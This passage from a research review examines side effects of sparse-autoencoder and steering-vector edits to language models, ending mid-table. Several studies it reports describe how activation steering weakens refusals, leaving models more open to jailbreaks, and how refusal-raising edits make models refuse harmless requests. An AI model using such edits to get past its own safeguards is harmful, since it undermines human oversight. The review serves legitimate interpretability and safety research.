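Later work relies more on observed activations when steering with many features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares methods that choose features by how their activations differ between examples with and without a desired behavior. On a detoxification task, one such method raised Llama 2 7B's success rate from 63% to 81%, and adding features with similar decoder directions raised it to 85%. The ranking within the chosen set was less reliable. The researchers kept the top 50 features and filled the other 50 places at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100.

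*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) also starts from activation statistics. Morise wanted to make Llama 3.1 8B generate a particular type of question about a topic, such as a question about causes or alternatives. Morise recorded how often each feature fired on examples of seven question types, then used the SAE's weights to estimate how each decoder direction would change those firing rates, and searched for a combination of directions that would move them toward the rates for the desired type. This method beat an earlier statistical method on six of the seven types, and for four types more than 90% of the generated questions were the intended type.

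These successes show that activation statistics can help find a combination of features that works. They are weaker evidence about any single feature, because a set can steer well even if some of its features do nothing. Researchers testing a causal claim about one feature can best use the statistics to choose candidates, then rank them by attribution and edit the most promising ones on new prompts.

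Activations also show which values a feature takes on ordinary text and what those values tend to mean. Templeton and colleagues sampled texts at activation levels between zero and each feature's maximum. At weaker activations, the Golden Gate feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A low clamped value may therefore represent something different from one near the maximum. The sampled text should also resemble the text on which researchers plan to steer the model. Templeton and colleagues' examples came from general web and research datasets and included none of the conversations used to finetune Claude, so they may not show clearly how features behave when the model talks to a user.

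## Experiments on behavior: intended and off-target effects

If an edit changes only its target, the model should behave differently where the feature matters and much as before elsewhere. Testing this requires asking the model many questions, most of them on subjects the feature's label doesn't mention. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in their 2024 study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, and most later studies of feature steering build on it.

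### Anthropic's study of social bias

The researchers chose 29 features, mostly related to bias, stereotypes and politics, from the millions in an SAE. They steered the model with each feature at nine strengths, or steering factors, between −20 and 20. At each strength, they gave the model two knowledge tests, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). They also gave it two bias tests, BBQ, which measures nine kinds of social bias, and a set of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They ran every test on every feature so they could see effects they had not been looking for.

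For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had the model complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unedited model offered several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" at 5, the model wrote "she" and added a comment on the history of women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead of completing the sentence.

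Within the range from −5 to 5, several features had the effects their labels suggest. Raising an anti-abortion feature from the bottom of the range to the top increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and doing the same with a left-wing politics feature reduced them by 47%. These figures appear to be percentage points. Other results were harder to predict. The gender bias awareness feature increased the gender bias score by 10% but the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature supposed to concern immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

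The comparison with the immigration feature is less surprising given the feature's full label, which describes immigrants taking jobs from native workers. Many questions about immigration are not about jobs, so a weak effect is plausible, but this does not explain the 21.6%.

Raising either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives" feature tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias. Moving "multiple perspectives" from 0 to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and left accuracy on BBQ about the same, whereas raising "neutrality and impartiality" reduced accuracy slightly. A third feature, for political neutrality, increased anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which the researchers interpret as neutrality. But if the questions have two options, a model that answers at random will also score 50%, so this result alone doesn't show that the model became more balanced.

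The smaller effects are uncertain because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error on a single question is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but the researchers acknowledge that the noise limited their ability to detect subtle effects.

### Prompts have side effects too

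The appendix also reports results from putting a political stance in the prompt without changing the activations. None of the abortion prompts mentioned immigration.

| Stance in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
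| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

Switching the prompt from "generally for" to "generally against" raised anti-immigration answers by 35 percentage points, more than steering with the anti-abortion feature did. Switching between the two strong stances raised them by only 8 points. The pattern is irregular, and Anthropic calls these experiments limited, but prompting seems to have side effects comparable to those of steering.

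The model's answers on abortion and immigration are therefore linked even when nobody edits its activations. One likely reason is that the two opinions often appear together in its training text. A model that takes on an anti-abortion stance, for whatever reason, may answer questions about immigration as someone with that stance typically would.

### Three explanations of an off-target effect

Age bias could rise for three reasons when a researcher steers with the gender bias feature:

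- **The effect runs through the target feature.** Paying more attention to gender stereotypes may lead the model to pay more attention to stereotypes in general, including those about age.
- **The edit directly changes something else.** The feature's decoder direction may overlap with a direction that later layers use for age. Age bias would then rise even if gender played no part.
- **The edit damages the model in general.** Almost any large push might make the model worse at reading questions, and its bias scores could change as a result.

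If clamping a feature affects age bias through the feature's target, that effect is a discovery about the feature. But if the clamp changes age directly, it is a fat-hand intervention for age bias, meaning that it acts on more than its target. General damage to the model is the most serious problem because it may also explain the intended effect.

In Anthropic's experiments, steering with the gender feature left accuracy on BBQ largely unchanged, which is evidence against general damage to the model as the explanation for the change in age bias. The results don't show whether steering changed age bias through its effect on gender. For abortion and immigration, the prompting results make it more plausible that steering changed the model's stance on immigration through its effect on abortion, the target, but the decoder direction could also have changed that stance directly.

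### When accuracy falls

General damage is much easier to see in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They recorded the features that fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped the candidates one at a time on 250 questions and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently. The edits kept the reconstruction error, so losing it can't explain the results. The requests in the table come from the WildGuard dataset, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

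| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Refusal feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model refuses more harmless requests because the clamped feature can no longer help it distinguish them from harmful ones. This side effect probably comes from the change to the target feature itself.

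Refusals don't appear to explain the lost accuracy, since the researchers found none among the steered model's answers to the knowledge and mathematics questions. On MMLU, the model had instead become much more likely to choose option C than any other. When the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead of the refusal feature, accuracy sometimes fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that the loss came from the strength of the edits and not from anything specific to refusal. The philosophy feature isn't an ideal control, though, because the researchers found it in the same Molotov cocktail refusal.

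Damage to the model doesn't explain all of the refusal feature's effects, since weaker edits also worked. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features to 4 and attacked the model with automatically generated text designed to prevent refusals. The attacks succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 54% without the edit. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 percentage points, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.

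In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared SAE steering with prompting more directly. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses SAE features to edit. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions under 14 such descriptions, explaining their reasoning as they went. Another language model rated each response out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behavior.

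| Model and method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

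A prompting baseline helps show whether the behavior itself causes the side effect. If being funny made a model worse at exams, a prompt that made it equally funny should also lower its accuracy. Prompting did not lower accuracy here, but it changed the behavior much less than steering did, and barely changed it on the larger model. The comparison on Llama 8B is the most informative. Combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the requested behavior and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone, so the behavior does not fully explain the loss in accuracy.

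The size of the loss is less certain. Sprejer and colleagues counted answers that were not in the required format as wrong, and these came mostly from incoherent responses. They also tested only Auto Steer's default strength, and weaker edits might have done less harm. Each edit involved several features, so the results can't show which ones caused the damage.

### Random features and edits of equal size

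Prompting changes behavior without directly editing activations. A random edit disturbs the activations but targets no particular behavior, so if it has the same effect as clamping the chosen feature, that effect probably has little to do with the feature.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this control on two small Qwen3 models. They added the decoder direction of either a refusal feature or a random feature at nearly every token. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models refused on three datasets.

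| Feature | 1.7B model, WildGuard | 1.7B model, mixed dataset | 4B model, XSTest | 4B model, mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 41.7% | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| Random | 0.9% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Refusal | 40.1% | 66.7% | 95.0% | 93.0% |

The control shows that not every edit makes these models refuse more. But steering with a random feature also had a large effect, almost eliminating refusals. On the mixed dataset, the larger model's refusal rate with the refusal feature was 17 percentage points higher than with no edit and 92 points higher than with the random feature. If both edits did the same general damage, 92 points would be the better estimate of what the refusal feature contributes. But there is little reason to assume equal damage, and the researchers don't explain how they chose the random feature.

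It is also unclear what the randomly steered models wrote. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so nonsense without such a phrase would count as compliance. The refusal feature itself reduced refusals almost to zero at higher strengths, which the researchers attribute to disrupted reasoning. The random feature may have disrupted the models in the same way at the strength the researchers used.

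In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen simultaneously suppressed three SAE features labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder" in a Qwen model. For comparison, they edited the activations along 50 random directions, at a strength that changed their length and direction by about as much. Suppressing the features filled recipes and tire-changing instructions with meaningless placeholders in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. The damage therefore depended on which directions the researchers edited as well as on the size of the edit.

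The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual automatic checks for degenerate text, which look for repeated phrases and unusual lengths, could flag nothing even when vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety.

Changing the same number of features is not enough to make two edits comparable. In *REINS*, zeroing random features may disturb the model much less than the main edit does, because most random features are inactive. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) add in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that comparing edits of equal total size is still unfair if one acts at a single layer and the other is spread over all layers.

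### Side effects of other steering vectors

The broadest surveys of side effects don't use SAEs. Their steering vectors are usually the average activation on prompts that show a behavior minus the average on prompts that don't. This difference can contain anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, so it may be less precise than a good SAE feature. But either vector can cause side effects in the same ways once it is added to the residual stream.

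Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five such methods on three models and 17 datasets. They steered toward one goal at a time, such as fewer hallucinations, and summarized the changes on every other kind of test as "entanglement":

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring prevents gains and losses from canceling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. But random variation between runs also counts as entanglement.

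Social behaviors, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgments changed the most. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, much less than the losses in the SAE studies. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues normally filtered out vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. When they turned off this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Some side effects differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so the shift can't be a general consequence of hallucinating less.

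Good benchmark scores can hide a more specific side effect. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and does as well as before on unrelated tests.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behavior that should stay the same does so. In this case, the model still refuses requests that really are harmful.
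- **Robustness specificity:** that related behavior also survives unusual or hostile prompts, such as jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B cover a standard difference-of-averages vector and partial orthogonalization, which first removes the vector's overlap with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The changes are in percentage points.

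| Measure | Unedited model | Difference of averages | Partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests | 84% | +8 | +9 |
| MMLU accuracy | 55% | −7 | −1 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | −4 | −3 |
| Safe responses to jailbreaks | 55% | −28 | −25 |

With partial orthogonalization, the model shows little damage except under jailbreak attempts. Its stable MMLU score is evidence against general damage. Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction barely improved resistance to jailbreaks, which is evidence against a direct change to that direction as the cause, although the vector could still overlap with something else that matters for safety.

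Goyal and Daumé suggest that the side effect comes from the intended change itself. In their explanation, jailbreaks make harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, so an edit that makes the model comply with harmless-looking requests also makes it comply with disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one model's activations, in which jailbreaks lie close to harmless requests, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

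### A map of 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects between 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness and admitting uncertainty. For each steering vector that reliably changed the behavior it targeted, they found the range of strengths at which the model's text didn't degenerate. They then generated responses to up to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, and another language model scored every response for all 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each behavior's score against steering strength became one entry in a cross-effect matrix, with rows for steered behaviors and columns for measured ones.

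Fitting a slope makes sense here because the edits were additive. A clamp raises a feature on some tokens and lowers it on others, so its effects could cancel out in an average. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition for a similar reason.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, far too little for general damage to explain the side effects. This result differs greatly from the collapse that He and colleagues observed with a random feature in Qwen3, most likely because Ong's team had excluded strengths that produced degenerate text.

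Many side effects also occurred in only one direction or changed sign when the two behaviors switched roles. Steering one of the models toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity of two steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

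Direct changes could still produce such reversals if the model detects a behavior along a different direction from the one that steers it. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers detect A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1). Adding A's vector raises the reading for B by 0.5, while adding B's vector lowers the reading for A by 0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so someone who checked only their overlap would expect no side effects.

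About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which steering made responses either more elaborate or more terse. An elaborate answer tends to score higher on initiative, depth of explanation and many other behaviors, so even a clean edit could have dozens of side effects. In unsteered text, however, the strongest pattern accounted for only about 9% or 10% of the variation in the scores. Steering therefore links behaviors in ways that ordinary prompts don't, and the links in the matrix may not hold in the unedited model.

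### Designs that separate the explanations

| Study | Steers with | Comparisons and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One SAE feature | Prompts, knowledge tests |
| O'Brien and colleagues | One or two SAE features | Prompts, knowledge and mathematics tests, an unrelated feature |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Several SAE features | Prompts, accuracy, coherence |
| He and colleagues | One SAE feature | A random feature |
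| *Steering grids* | One or three SAE features | Random directions of matched size, several measures of coherence |
| Siu and colleagues | Other vectors | Reasoning tests, a filter for disruptive vectors |
| Goyal and Daumé | Other vectors | Fluency, accuracy, jailbreaks, removal of overlap |
| Ong and colleagues | Other vectors | Random directions, a range of strengths without degenerate text |

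Most of these checks test for general damage to the model. The evidence against such damage is strongest when the effect appears at low clamping strength, the model stays accurate and coherent, and random edits of the same size at the same layer and tokens don't produce the effect. The SAE studies of bias and refusal each lack part of this evidence.

It is harder to tell whether an off-target effect results from the change in the intended behavior or comes directly from the edit. Comparing the edit with a prompt can help if both change the intended behavior by the same amount. Suppose both raise anti-abortion answers by 30 points, but the prompt raises anti-immigration answers by 5 points and the edit raises them by 20. The extra 15 points would suggest that the edit also changed anti-immigration answers directly. Anthropic compared the two methods without matching their effects on the intended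 behavior. A prompt may also change other answers directly, since its wording may suggest a whole political outlook.

Partial orthogonalization removes the overlap with one suspected direction, so it tests for one direct route at a time. A more general test is to block the intended route. A researcher could steer with the gender bias feature at one layer and then, at a later layer, restore whatever represents gender bias to its unedited value. If age bias still rose, the edit must have affected it by another route. None of the studies in the table did this. The researcher would need to know which later activity represents gender bias, and couldn't learn that from the model's answers.

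## Experiments inside the network: how far an edit to one feature spreads

In a small artificial network, a researcher can know in advance which activity represents which concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a model to compress 32 numbers into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each number stood for a concept, and most were zero at any one time. The model dropped the 10 concepts that mattered least to its training score and represented the other 22 well, each along a known direction. Bal then trained SAEs on the 8-dimensional activations, edited their features, and compared the effects with the ground truth.

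### Testing edits against known concepts

For each concept, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the concept's direction, ignoring the sign. A similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a successful match. Bal then gave the model inputs in which only that concept was present, set the matched feature to zero, and calculated

ablation specificity = average fall in the concept's output ÷ average absolute change in the other outputs

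A ratio of 100 means the concept's output fell 100 times as far as the other outputs moved on average. A ratio near 1 means the edit changed the concept's output about as much as it changed the others.

Bal compared a good SAE, which kept the four most active features on each input, with a deliberately poor one that kept 13. The median specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and zero for the poor one. After Bal retrained both with a more reproducible procedure, the medians were 133.8 and 68.3. The poor SAE's two medians are not directly comparable because the second covers only successful matches.

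Even a ratio of 134 doesn't rule out a fat-hand edit. The other 31 outputs together moved by 31/134, or 23%, of the target's change. That is negligible if spread evenly, but it would matter if most of it fell on one concept.

Some matches were causally inert, meaning the matched feature never fired when the concept was present, so ablating it did nothing. In the first run, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matches were inert. That is 77% of all its matches, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of successful matches. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having reached 0.90. In the second run, 3 of the poor SAE's 18 successful matches were inert, as were 2 of the good SAE's 22.

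The good SAE's inert matches had similarities above 0.999. They arose because the model represented pairs of concepts with opposite directions, which saved space. Feature 78 pointed along the direction of concept 1 and therefore opposite to concept 8, so it matched both when Bal ignored the sign of the similarity. It fired every time concept 1 was present, with an ablation specificity of 535, but never for concept 8, because feature activations can't be negative.

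A rule that took the sign into account would have rejected the match with concept 8. But when Bal forced feature 78 to a negative value, concept 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The other four inert matches of this kind behaved the same way, with ratios between 143 and 261. Clamping a feature to a negative value to see how the model behaves without one concept may therefore add another.

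Bal found a second cause of inert matches in the poor SAE. A feature can have roughly the right decoder direction but repeatedly fail to rank among the 13 most active.

Bal then applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. The true directions are unknown in a real model, so Bal estimated each one from eight prompts about the concept and eight other prompts, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts met this threshold, and one of those matches was inert. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so a typical ablation affected words related to its concept only a little more than words related to the other concepts.

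This ratio is far below those in the artificial model, but there were only seven matches, and the estimated directions may be poor. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The low ratio could mean that edits spread widely in real models, or that many of the features were wrong for their concepts.

### The same edit in different contexts

Without a list of true concepts, researchers can still repeat an edit and see whether it does the same thing each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes such a test on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers ablated one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active. In each context, they recorded the change in the model's logits, its scores for every possible next token. They then measured how well the changes agreed:

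consistency = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs of contexts i and j

Here Δᵢ is the list of logit changes in context i. A feature with the same kind of effect in every context scores close to 1, even if the effect varies in size.

The researchers compared value-like features, which carry fixed information such as a city's country, with pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They found the value-like features by searching for a set that could change a city's country without changing its other attributes. For the pointer-like features, they took those active on at least 90% of the examples in a task such as copying, applying made-up rules or translating words.

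| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | Another low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 (1%) |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

The SAEs use different methods to keep most features inactive. In a low-dimensional pattern, a feature's effects vary between contexts but stay mostly within a few directions. Value-like features showed this pattern much more often than pointer-like ones, but very few features of either kind had one consistent effect.

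This is expected for pointer-like features, since a feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The model's performance also depends on these features. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the label the prompt had assigned to them. Ablating nine features at the last token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

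Inconsistent effects are therefore not evidence of a fat-hand edit. Giving someone $10,000 might greatly improve their health if they are poor and do little if they are rich, yet it could be a clean intervention on income in both cases. But a claim about a feature's effect should state the kind of prompt it covers, since a test on one prompt may not predict the effect on another.

The counts also depend on the researchers' cutoffs. Their method detected no clear pattern, not even a diffuse one, for 159 of the 239 pointer-like features and for 38% to 62% of the value-like features, depending on the SAE. These features' effects may still have something in common that the categories miss.

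*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* gives a graded measure of the same thing. Its author added a small multiple of a decoder direction at the last token and compared the logit change in each context with the average change. The typical similarity, ignoring sign, was around 0.6 in GPT-2 Small and above 0.8 in Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models had more layers left to run after the edit (at least 13, compared with four in GPT-2 and one in Pythia), so the difference may come from where the edit was made as much as from the models or their SAEs.

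### Several features at once

A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by taking the 16 most active features at one token and removing random selections of them. Everything else in the activation, including the reconstruction error, stayed the same. For each of 384 selections, they recorded a response such as how strongly the model preferred the correct answer. They then fitted a model in which each feature contributes a fixed amount and the contributions add up:

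additivity residual = average squared error of the best additive fit ÷ variance of the response

The residual is zero if the individual effects add up exactly. At 0.05, interactions between features account for 5% of the variation.

The residual from an additive fit can be small even when two features interact strongly. Suppose the response is 0 with neither feature, 2 with either one alone, and 6 with both. The best additive fit predicts −0.5, 2.5 and 5.5, so it is always off by 0.5. The variance over the four combinations is 4.75, so the residual is 0.25/4.75, or about 0.05, of the variance. Yet removing the first feature lowers the response by 4 if the second is present and by only 2 if it is absent.

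Ma and colleagues' main tests covered six behaviors in each of three models, and the median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Individual effects alone ranked new selections almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual responses. Adding a joint effect for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996.

The experiment also provides evidence that SAE features are better units than arbitrary directions. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total and covered the same part of the activation space. The mixtures had a higher median residual in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral 7B, the median rose from 0.022 to 0.120 for subject-verb agreement but barely changed for comparing numbers.

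Smaller edits interacted less. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. The residual was also usually lower in later layers, where less of the network remains to combine the effects.

Additive predictions did much worse in a steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and colleagues added 16 published decoder directions, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They tried 1,024 combinations, fitted their predictive models to half of them and tested on the rest. Summing individual effects gave a rank correlation of 0.587, and including pairs raised it to 0.779. Including pairs also reduced the unexplained share of the variation from 64.2% to 38.9%.

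Steering at several layers may explain part of the difference, because a vector added early changes the activations that later vectors are added to. The choice of outcome may also contribute. An answer changes from wrong to right only when one option's score overtakes another's, so two edits may each leave the answer wrong but correct it together, even if their effects on the scores are additive.

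### Predicting and reducing the spread

If researchers could predict an edit's side effects from the SAE, they could choose cleaner features before steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* tests such predictions on 300 features in each of four models. It measures spread by counting the features in a later SAE whose activations change by more than 0.05, then dividing by the size of the logit change. The predictors include how closely other decoder directions cluster around the feature's own, how often the feature fires with others, and how strongly its direction promotes particular tokens.

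The author used these predictors to choose a "clean" and a "messy" group of features, then steered with both on new text. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Consistency, clean vs. messy | Spread, clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | 0.68 vs. 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs. 0.214* | 0.433 vs. 0.450 |
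| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs. 0.212* | 0.209 vs. 0.281 |

The clean group did better on both measures only in GPT-2. Spread was about a quarter lower in the clean group for Llama, but only 4% lower for Gemma. In GPT-2, editing a clean feature still changed an average of 12 later features, compared with 15 for a messy one.

In GPT-2, features with more crowded decoder directions tended to affect more of the later features (rank correlation 0.47). Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) report in *Look Before You Steer* that crowding can also make a feature easier to steer with. For each feature, they found the smallest multiple of its decoder direction that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE of about 65,000 features, more crowded features tended to need smaller multiples (rank correlation −0.435 across 89 features). The correlation was stronger in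 Gemma-2-9B (−0.546), weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and absent among the features that could raise refusals in Qwen3-8B.

Khan and colleagues suggest that adding a crowded feature's decoder direction also moves the activation along the directions of neighboring features, so a small edit is enough if those directions promote refusal too. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of other features.

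If this explanation is right, the edit is fat-handed, and the neighbors cause some of the increase in refusals. But a feature whose neighbors point toward refusal probably points that way itself, so it might need only a small edit even without the neighbors' effect. Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects, so their experiment can't show whether the features that are easiest to steer with also have the most side effects.

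Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) instead change the steering vector itself in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. To measure a vector's effects, they had a steered Gemma-2-2B write short texts, fed the texts back through the model, and recorded how the average feature activations differed from those on unsteered text. In an example they call cherry-picked, steering with a feature that fires on the month in phrases like "1st of January" made the model write the digits of years. The month feature was not among the ten features that increased most. The largest increase, more than three times the next, was in a feature that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning.

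They measured these effects for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear model:

predicted effects = vM + b

Here v is the steering vector, M is a learned matrix, and b is a change common to all the vectors. To target feature j, they combined the column of M for that feature, Mⱼ, with a correction for the common change:

s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The first term points toward vectors that raise the target, and the second subtracts a direction associated with the common change. Chalnev and colleagues tested the resulting vectors on nine topics, such as London and weddings. Another language model rated the generated text for topic and coherence, and they multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1. At the best strength for each topic, the new vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.129 for ordinary decoder directions. For London, the scores were 0.538 and 0.006.

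The method improves control, but the scores measure only topic and coherence, not whether other side effects became rarer. The improved vector is also no longer the feature's decoder direction, so its success is not evidence about what the feature does in the unedited model.

### An SAE as a measuring instrument

Several of these results rely on an SAE to detect what changed, and SAEs can misrepresent edited activations. One reason is that feature activations can't be negative. Another, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, is that steering vectors can be unlike the activations an SAE was trained on. That paper applied SAEs to steering vectors alone, whereas in *Pre-Intervention Prediction* the later SAE encodes a whole activation after a small edit, which should look much more like its training data. The problem is likely to be worse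 for large clamps.

Bal's artificial model shows that an SAE can also miss a change. Forcing feature 78 to a negative value raised concept 8, but the feature matched to concept 8 was feature 78 itself, which never fires for that concept. A researcher who monitored only that feature would see no sign of concept 8. A change that ends up in the later SAE's reconstruction error would also not appear in any feature activation.

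Counts of changed features are also hard to compare between models. A large SAE may split one concept into several features, so one change can add several to the count. A threshold of 0.05 may be tiny relative to typical activations in one SAE and substantial in another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* tracks later features only if they fire frequently, so it could miss a change in a rare but important one.

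Chalnev and colleagues fed the generated text back through the model, which avoids running the SAE on edited activations. But this method only detects changes that affect what the model writes, and their texts were 32 tokens long. Measuring logits avoids the SAE altogether but doesn't show which internal variables produced the change.

### How many edits are fat-handed

None of these studies measured how often an edit is fat-handed, and the answer depends on what counts as a variable. An error-kept edit to one feature is never fat-handed if the variables are the features in the SAE's code, but nearly every edit is if they are the model's projections onto the decoder directions. Among the refusal-related features that Khan and colleagues studied in the larger Gemma-2-2B SAE, the average cosine similarity to the closest other feature was 0.55. An edit of size 10 along one of these features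 therefore typically moves the activation by about 5.5 along the closest other feature's direction.

However, the later layers may not respond to that overlap, and counting the later features that changed can't show whether they do. For example, if year features become active after a month feature, that may be a normal effect of the month feature.

None of these studies blocked the target's influence on later layers to see whether the outcome still changed. The experiments that directly tracked a single feature's effects inside language models also used ablations or small additions at one token. They do not show how far the effects spread when a researcher clamps a feature to several times its usual maximum on every token.

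## Experiments on reconstruction error: does it confound steering results?

A spliced edit drops the reconstruction error, which changes the model's computation even when no feature is clamped. An error-kept edit avoids this, but part of the concept may remain in the error. The effect of changing a feature may also depend on what is in the error, because later layers process the whole activation at once.

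### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

The damage from a splice varies widely. In most of the layers Jin and colleagues tried, a splice left their robot model almost unable to complete a task. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measured the damage for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. They trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP's image encoder and steered by amplifying every feature that was active on an image. The table shows the percentage of images CLIP classified correctly on three datasets. The third row appears to be the same kind of steering without the reconstruction error.

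| Activation | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
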